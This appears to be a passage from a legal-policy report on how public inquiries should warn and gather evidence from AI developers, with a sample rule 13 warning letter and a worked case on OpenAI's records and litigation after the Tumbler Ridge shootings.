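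Green's team also found little evidence that lawyers used the process to weaken criticism. After the first round of comments on the HBOS report, the regulators strengthened some criticisms. But much of this evidence came from people who had written reports, and few of them would admit that a lawyer had persuaded them to soften one. Outsiders cannot check, because they cannot compare the drafts with the final text. An inquiry could address this doubt by recording each change it makes after a reply, with the reason, and publishing a summary alongside its report.

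The defenders' best argument is that the process makes reports more accurate. Ten of the 12 report authors who had used it and gave evidence to Green found it generally helpful, partly because it caught factual errors. A report on a developer will be full of timestamps, version numbers and internal jargon, so a draft will almost certainly contain mistakes.

Lawyers who agree on the duty to be fair disagree about rules 13 to 15. Green wanted them revoked. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, would end only the compulsory warning. Louis Blom-Cooper, a barrister, argued in a submission published by Discover Leveson that ministers had no power to make a rule restraining a chair from criticising people. In 2024 a House of Lords committee decided that better guidance would be enough. Ireton (2025), an academic at Nottingham Law School, considers that decision a mistake.

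Ireton's explanation of the disagreement is convincing. Some inquiries send their own staff to interview witnesses, and the staff can put criticisms to them during the interview. A letter then mostly repeats what was said. Other inquiries ask witnesses to write their own statements, so a person may first learn what the panel thinks from the letter. An inquiry into an AI company could reduce its need for letters by interviewing the reviewers and engineers itself, but it would still have to write to everyone it meant to criticise while the rules remain in force.

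### Whom to warn about a shared decision

In the Leeds case, an automatic filter flagged the man's chats, a reviewer read some of them, a manager closed the case, and the board had decided how many reviewers to employ. The reviewer, the manager and the board will each be tempted to blame the others or the filter.

A model cannot receive a warning letter because it is not a person. If the report found that the chatbot had given the attacker dangerous advice, readers would take that as criticism of the developer, so the developer should get the letter. If another company had built the app around the model, the inquiry might have to warn both companies.

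| Recipient | Criticism that the evidence might support | What the recipient needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Dismissed an early flag too quickly | The screen as it looked that day; workload and training records |
| Duty manager | Closed the case without reading the chats | Access logs; the reporting rules then in force |
| Engineers responsible for the filter | Knew that it missed serious threats | Test results; messages about its settings |
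| Directors | Knew of a backlog and did nothing | Board papers and minutes |
| Developer | Left nobody clearly responsible for calling the police | Job descriptions; every version of the reporting rules |

The inquiry should write individually to any director whom the report will criticise, whether by name or in a way that lets readers work out who is meant. A letter to the company would not protect the only director responsible for safety. The same applies to a reviewer whom the report calls "Reviewer 7", because her colleagues will recognise her.

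An inquiry should not send warning letters to everyone involved in the case, because these letters frighten people and cost money. If it does not intend to criticise a junior reviewer, it can interview her as a witness without sending her a warning letter.

The panel also has to allow for hindsight. Suppose the filter gave 2,000 accounts the same danger score in a year and one of those users attacked somebody. Going by the score alone, the estimated risk was 1 in 2,000 for each account, so closing the case might have been reasonable unless the chats contained something unusual. The manager can make this argument only if she can see how the company handled the other accounts. The inquiry should obtain figures on those accounts, with users' identities removed, before it drafts the criticism.

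### Evidence that a person can answer

A reviewer who may be criticised on the basis of a long log file needs a short, readable extract, an explanation of each field, and the full file in case the extract is misleading. She also needs to see what was on her screen at the time. A log may show that the filter had marked a chat "urgent" at 14:02, even though the review software never displayed that label. The developer should recreate the screen using the version of the software in use that day, and the inquiry should have an expert check the reconstruction.

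If the criticism relies on a replay, the person or company being criticised needs the model version, the settings, the exact inputs and the number of runs, including runs that did not support the criticism. The developer will have its own specialists to repeat the test, but a former employee will not, so the inquiry should let her expert propose a few extra runs on the developer's machines.

If some of this material is too sensitive to send by email, the inquiry can let her read it under supervision.

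### Warning an engineer abroad

A warning letter does not order anyone to do anything, so sending one to California raises fewer jurisdictional problems than sending a notice to produce. The practical difficulty is finding the recipient. The Lampard Inquiry may ask a current or former employer for contact details without revealing why. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Procedure Inquiry Direction No 11 Warning Letters* (2022) treated a letter as validly served if it was sent to the email address the recipient had supplied, or otherwise by recorded post. An inquiry writing to an engineer in San Francisco should use both methods and ask for an acknowledgement.

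It should also assume the letter may leak. A British court could find it hard to enforce a duty of confidence against someone in California, and opponents in an American lawsuit might demand a copy. The engineer should see an American lawyer before replying, because prosecutors or claimants there may be able to use what she writes.

### What to infer from a refusal to attend

Suppose this engineer made the filter less sensitive six weeks before the attack, and now refuses to testify in London or by video. The Inquiries Act 2005 has no rule on what a chair should infer from the refusal. English civil courts use common sense to decide this. In a 2021 case about a postman whose job applications Royal Mail had rejected, the UK Supreme Court suggested considering whether the missing witness was available, what they could have said, what other evidence there was and how much the point mattered.

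If emails already suggest that the engineer changed the filter to save reviewers' time, and only she could offer another explanation, her absence could make the chair more willing to accept what the emails suggest. Without such emails, the chair cannot make that finding from her absence alone, because *Mahon* requires evidence that supports it.

The chair should also consider her reasons for refusing. Illness would be a good reason, but cost would be a poor one, because Singh and Jay thought that an inquiry's power to pay expenses was wide enough to cover a witness's travel from abroad. A chair should infer nothing from a valid claim of privilege against self-incrimination, and little from a refusal to travel if the engineer has answered written questions fully. If her employer forbade her to speak, any inference should be against the employer. A chair has a firmer basis for an inference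 when a company refuses to produce notes in its own files than when an individual refuses to travel.

The chair should tell the person in advance what she may infer. Otherwise the inference itself becomes a criticism without warning.

### A sample letter

The facts below are invented. The recipient was the developer's duty manager in San Francisco.

> **Confidential: warning letter under rule 13 of the Inquiry Rules 2006**
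>
> 4 May 2027
>
> The chair is considering whether to criticise you in her report. She has not made up her mind, and she has no power to decide whether you broke the law. She may criticise you for deciding on 11 February 2026 not to report the Account to the police without having read the conversation of 9 February, although the company's rules required duty managers to read every flagged conversation before closing a case. The safety filter flagged conversations on 2, 6 and 9 February. In the last of these, the user named the place that he attacked on 14 March. At 15:04 on 10 February, a reviewer recommended telling the police. You closed the case at 09:12 the next day and wrote "no specific target". The access log shows you opening the conversations of 2 and 6 February, but not the one of 9 February. We enclose the three conversations, the reviewer's note, your note, the access log with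 a guide to reading it, the rules in force that day, and a reconstruction of the screen you used. Did your screen show the conversation of 9 February? How many other cases did you have that morning? Had anyone told you to close cases faster or to avoid reporting users? Which records or witnesses have we missed? Please reply by 1 June 2027, in writing or by video. If you need more time or more documents, please tell us as soon as you can. You may show this letter to your recognised lawyer, but please ask us before showing it to anybody else, including your employer. You may apply for help with legal costs. If you do not reply, the chair will decide on the evidence she has, but she will not treat your silence alone as proof of the criticism.

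The letter accuses the manager of one act on one morning. It does not claim that calling the police would have prevented the attack, a claim that would need evidence about what the police could have done in the following month. A letter alleging that she "failed to protect the public" would give her nothing specific to answer.

She might reply that the case screen displayed only two conversations at a time and hid the rest behind a link that did not work. If the developer's bug tracker confirmed this, the chair should drop the criticism of her and would then need to write to the company, and perhaps to whoever knew about the broken link and did not fix it.

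## A worked case: the Tumbler Ridge chat records

Police, litigants and a regulator have tried to find out what OpenAI knew about Jesse Van Rootselaar, the 18-year-old who killed eight people and then herself in the Tumbler Ridge shootings of 10 February 2026. No commission of inquiry has examined the shootings. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) was the first to get her chats. The victims' families and the province of British Columbia now have them as evidence in a Californian court, and the provincial privacy commissioner is still in litigation over documents he first requested in February.

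| Who asked | Under what power | For which records | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCMP | Police powers in a criminal investigation | The chats and related evidence | OpenAI gave them the chats after the shooting |
| Federal ministers | None; they called a meeting | An explanation of why OpenAI had not told the police | OpenAI's representatives met them |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | None; it negotiated | OpenAI's safety protocols | OpenAI agreed to give access |
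| Chief coroner | Provincial law on coroners | Whatever the inquest turns out to need | The coroner announced the inquest in March |
| Privacy commissioner, in February | An initial request, before any investigation | OpenAI's policies and practices, and Van Rootselaar's interactions with its products | OpenAI did not comply |
| Privacy commissioner, in September | An order, presumably under provincial privacy law | The information he had requested in February | OpenAI has asked a court to review the order |
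| Provincial government | None; it asked | The chat history | OpenAI refused |
| Families, school district and province | Civil lawsuits in California | The chats, and in time the evidence behind OpenAI's decision | The chats are in the court file, and the judge has refused to keep most of the material secret |

### What OpenAI did in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged violent conversations on Van Rootselaar's account. Staff reviewed them, and the company closed the account without telling the police. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* cites a Wall Street Journal report that several employees had urged senior leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI has said the chats did not show the credible and imminent risk it required before doing so. Van Rootselaar later got round the ban by opening a second account.

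British Columbia's lawsuit alleges more specifically that the reviewers judged her a credible risk and recommended referring her to the authorities, and that OpenAI's leadership rejected the recommendation, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. No court has tested this claim. The province's lawyers may have relied partly on the newspaper's reporting, so the agreement between the two accounts is only weak confirmation.

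An investigator could not settle the matter from the chats alone and would also need the reviewers' notes, their messages to managers and the referral rule in force that month. All of these were already eight months old on the day of the attack. OpenAI had evidently kept the chats, since it gave them to the police, but it is not publicly known whether it also kept the internal messages.

The province says OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's name, email address and internet addresses for both accounts. If so, an investigator should also ask what checks OpenAI ran to stop banned users from coming back, and whether those checks linked the two accounts before the shooting. A demand that named only the account closed in June would miss this information.

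### The first weeks after the shooting

On 23 February the federal government summoned OpenAI's safety officials to explain why the company had not alerted the police, as The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026) describes. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, and other ministers met company representatives, according to Unpublished's *Privacy commissioner to release results of investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026). A minister's summons cannot compel anyone to attend such a meeting or to tell the truth under oath, but OpenAI had commercial and political reasons to attend.

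A meeting like this can produce an explanation within days, which no court order could do. But the company chooses whom to send and what to bring. A ministry can help later investigators most by writing down the company's exact answers and asking it to confirm them.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, negotiated access to OpenAI's protocols. Specialists can use them to judge whether a rule for reporting dangerous users makes sense and whether staff could realistically follow it. The protocols would not necessarily show how staff applied the rule to one account in June 2025. They may also have changed since then, so the institute would need the old versions as well as the current ones.

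Police also acted to preserve evidence held by online companies. Under Canada's Criminal Code, an officer can, without a judge's approval, demand that a company keep data for 21 days, and a judge can extend this to 90 days. A company in California may doubt that either binds it, so Canadian police would be wise to send a preservation request through American authorities too. OpenAI gave the RCMP the chats after the shooting, but it is unclear whether the company volunteered them or was answering a legal demand. This matters to anyone who wants a copy from the police, because a treaty request would restrict what the RCMP could do with the chats.

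In March, British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest. A coroner in the province can summon witnesses and records, and the jury can recommend changes. If OpenAI's staff attend, the inquest may be the first public hearing in Canada at which they are questioned. A summons sent to San Francisco would raise the same problems as a commission's notice.

### The privacy commissioner's order

In February, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia (OIPC) asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about "the specific interactions that its applications had" with Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports the office's statement that OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September.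 OpenAI then applied to the Supreme Court of British Columbia for judicial review. The commissioner announced the application on 27 October, according to the OIPC's *Newsroom* page.

The order probably rests on the province's Personal Information Protection Act, which lets the commissioner require documents in a person's custody or control. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites the same Act as the provincial basis for the earlier joint investigation of ChatGPT. An organisation that disobeys an order under the Act can be fined up to C$100,000, which is far more than the £1,000 fine possible in a British inquiry but still a small sum for OpenAI.

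The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information, including details from uploaded files or other users' chats, and whether that use was appropriate given that its responses might influence behaviour. This gives him a good reason to demand the chats and records of how the system produced its answers. He has a weaker claim to messages about whether to call the police. His lawyers could argue that deciding whether to disclose a user's information is also a decision about personal information, but OpenAI could fairly reply that he is stretching a privacy law to cover public safety.

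The Canadian Press does not give OpenAI's grounds for the challenge, and the company did not immediately respond to its questions. The commissioner's office says the dispute concerns "certain documents", so OpenAI may have accepted other parts of the order. OpenAI could be arguing that the demand is too broad, that complying risks interfering with the police, or that the commissioner lacks authority over a Californian company. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Scassa, a Canadian law professor, writes that big American companies "seem to like to challenge the jurisdiction" of Canada's privacy commissioners, and gives Clearview AI and Facebook as examples.

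If OpenAI does make that argument, the commissioner should have the stronger case. British Columbia's courts ask whether there is a real and substantial connection with the province, and the user, the victims and the conversations were all there. OpenAI has a right to have a judge check the order, and using it does not amount to hiding evidence. But court review takes time, and more than nine months after the commissioner's request, the court had not yet decided whether he could have the documents.

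### Suing in OpenAI's home state

British Columbia also asked OpenAI for the chat history, and OpenAI refused. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, confirmed this on 21 September when she announced a lawsuit against the company in the federal court in San Francisco (Weichel, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). One likely reason for the refusal is that the province had been planning the lawsuit since July, and few companies would volunteer evidence to a government about to sue them. OpenAI may also have thought that American law forbade it to disclose the chats.

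The province and the local school district are suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on eight counts, including negligence. Weichel quotes the province's allegation that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The plaintiffs want the cost of the emergency response and a new school, changes to ChatGPT, and the chats. Victims and their families had already brought 37 lawsuits in the United States.

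OpenAI replied that it "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials". It gave the RCMP the chats, met ministers and let the AI Safety Institute see its protocols, but it refused the province and did not comply with the commissioner's request. One could argue that police investigate crimes under rules that protect users, and that a company should be slower to give a user's private writing to anyone else. That is a good defence for withholding the chats, but a weaker one for withholding the company's own policies, which the commissioner also requested, because they contain no one's confidential information except OpenAI's.

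A lawsuit can require more records than the chats. Some of the province's other allegations, for example, concern OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. The province alleges that OpenAI told ChatGPT in the spec to "assume best intentions" and added a firm rule against helping with violence only in December 2025. But OpenAI says in the spec that its released models do not fully follow it. To prove what ChatGPT was told to do in a particular conversation, the claimants will need the hidden system instructions and the model version from that day.

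The province also points out that OpenAI's privacy policy for Canadian users allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. This weakens any claim that privacy prevented the company from calling the police, but it does not establish that the company had a duty to call, because the policy did not require disclosure.

### Where OpenAI says the evidence is

OpenAI wants the American court to dismiss the families' lawsuits so that they can be heard in British Columbia. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company says the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials relevant to the case are there, and that a Californian court cannot subpoena them. By 18 September it had filed dozens of motions to dismiss. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that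 OpenAI also argues that the parties could compel evidence more easily in the province, and that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health care, firearms rules and schools.

This is a serious argument. To defend itself against the claim that one phone call would have prevented the shootings, OpenAI needs to know what the police would have done after the call. The officers who could answer are in Canada. An American judge can ask a Canadian court to question them, but that is slower than issuing a subpoena, and the Canadian court may narrow the request.

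Sharma answered that the decision not to report Van Rootselaar was made in the United States. The reviewers, their managers and most of OpenAI's documents are presumably there too. Each side is right about where part of the evidence is, and neither court can easily compel all of it.

OpenAI's position in its California motion looks awkward beside its challenge to the commissioner's order. It tells a California judge that British Columbia is the right place to compel evidence, while asking a British Columbia judge to review an order compelling some of its own. The positions can be reconciled, because the evidence OpenAI says is easier to get in the province mostly belongs to other people, and because a company can accept a court's authority while disputing a regulator's. Still, the commissioner's lawyers have good reason to quote the motion.

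The company argued the reverse when Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for copying their articles, saying that the United States was clearly the more appropriate place for the dispute. Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal for Ontario disagreed and found a good arguable case that some OpenAI companies were carrying on business in Ontario. Any company would choose the court that suits it best, and the location of the evidence differs between the two cases. But the Ontario ruling will help Canadian investigators who have to show that OpenAI does business in their province.

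If the American judge sends the families' lawsuits to Canada, she can attach conditions. The families should ask her to make OpenAI agree to accept the authority of British Columbia's courts and to produce its American records there. The records condition is harder to get. When American courts sent the claims over the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal to India, the trial judge made the chemical company Union Carbide accept American rules on disclosure. An appeals court removed that condition in 1987 because it bound only one side. A condition that applied to both sides would have a better chance.

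### The ruling of 3 December 2026

By autumn, the claimants had quoted Van Rootselaar's chats in their complaints to the court in San Francisco and attached the full logs as an exhibit, all under seal. How they obtained the logs is not publicly known. OpenAI asked the judge to keep the material secret.

District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley mostly refused the sealing request. American courts presume that the public may see court documents, so a party that wants to seal a complaint must give specific and compelling reasons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her view that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published many of the chats. The magazine Mother Jones had printed extracts in September and November.

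One of OpenAI's three reasons for secrecy was that early disclosure could harm the RCMP's investigation, a concern it said the RCMP had raised in British Columbia's courts. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP knew about the request but took no position on it, and that the province opposed sealing. Corley was unwilling to protect a police investigation when the police had not asked her to. An inquiry that meets the same objection should ask the police for their position in writing, since the developer may be more worried about disclosure than the police are.

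She also rejected what she called a "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest.

OpenAI's remaining argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, the American law that limits when a provider may disclose what its users wrote. Corley found that OpenAI, which had to make the case because it was asking for secrecy, had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That leaves open whether the Act does apply, and another developer might succeed with better evidence of how it stores and uses chats. Other judges also do not have to follow a district judge's decision.

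The setting also limits the ruling's use to investigators. Corley was deciding whether the public could see documents already in the court's file. She did not order OpenAI to give a user's chats to anybody or decide whether it had been negligent. An inquiry could still use the ruling to press a developer that cites the Act in a one-line refusal. The developer should have to explain why the Act covers its service and why no exception applies. The inquiry could also ask OpenAI which exception it relied on when it gave Van Rootselaar's chats to the RCMP.

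Corley granted the claimants' request to black out practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons. She also allowed one person's name to be blacked out in the province's complaint. The claimants also wanted to remove some sexual content because it might relate to a minor. She refused because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

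The claimants must file the complaints publicly by 8 December, with only those redactions. The exhibit with the full logs will take longer, as the two sides have seven days to discuss what to black out and must file a joint motion 14 days after that. OpenAI could ask an appeals court to step in. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, had applied to join the case and argue for unsealing, but Corley's decision made that unnecessary.

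Investigators in Canada will be able to read the complaints without asking a court for help. They should treat the complaints with some caution, because the claimants' lawyers chose which passages to quote. The full logs will be much better evidence, particularly of any times ChatGPT refused to help or suggested that Van Rootselaar talk to someone.

### What a commission could have added

None of the existing investigations covers the whole chain of events. The commissioner is looking at personal information, and the California court will decide only what the parties dispute. If they settle, the court may decide nothing, and the internal documents could stay under a confidentiality order. The inquest has the widest scope, but its jury will hear the evidence once and then disband.

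OpenAI has, perhaps unintentionally, made a good case for a commission. It told the American court that the lawsuits would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". A commission could examine those institutions and the company together. It could ask what OpenAI's reviewers saw, and what an RCMP duty officer would have done with a report from them in June 2025. The province's claim about one telephone call and OpenAI's defence both depend on the answer. If OpenAI believes the police could not have acted on its report, it has something to gain from a commission that can question them.

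Canada has a recent model in the Mass Casualty Commission. After a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia in April 2020, the federal and provincial governments announced a review with no power to compel evidence. The victims' families protested, and within days the governments replaced it with the commission, a joint public inquiry that had that power. It reported in March 2023.

A joint commission would have mattered at Tumbler Ridge because the RCMP is a federal force. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1978 that a Quebec commission could investigate particular crimes by RCMP officers but not how the force was managed. A commission appointed by British Columbia alone might therefore have been unable to examine how the RCMP handles warnings from technology companies.

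A commission would also have depended less on one party's decision to keep suing. British Columbia's government lost power in the autumn. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that Sharma, the departing attorney general, called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that his government would continue the lawsuit. The province was still a claimant when Corley ruled. A new government can also close a commission, but the families would see it do so.

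### What it would have met

A commission appointed in March 2026 could have served OpenAI with a summons within weeks, but it would probably have ended up in the same position as the privacy commissioner is now. OpenAI could have asked a Canadian court to review the summons, and the commission would have had a good argument that its power covered a company doing business in the province. Even if the commission had won, an American court would not have been obliged to enforce the summons. British Columbia is now suing in the same federal court that turned away the Manitoba commission in 1973. A province can use that court's powers as a claimant, but a commission it sets up probably cannot.

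The terms of reference would also have needed careful drafting. In 1990 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped an Ontario inquiry whose terms named a woman and a company and closely followed the wording of a criminal offence. Criminal law is a federal matter, and the province had in effect set up a criminal investigation without the usual protections for suspects. Terms focused on whether OpenAI or Altman had "aided" the shooter would have invited the same challenge. Terms about how companies and police handle warnings of violence would have been safer and covered the same records.

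The commission could have obtained a good deal of evidence without winning any of these disputes. The RCMP had the chats and could have supplied a copy, subject to any conditions attached when it received them. Canadian police, doctors and teachers would have had to testify. OpenAI might have sent an executive voluntarily, as it sent representatives to meet ministers. The commission could also have invited the reviewers to testify by video with their names withheld.

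The messages between the reviewers and OpenAI's leaders would have been the hardest records to get, and still are. The families and the province have the best chance of obtaining them, through disclosure in California if their lawsuits survive there. A commission appointed in March could have helped itself most by writing to OpenAI that month to ask it to preserve those messages, and by later asking the claimants' lawyers to seek the American judge's permission to share whatever they received.
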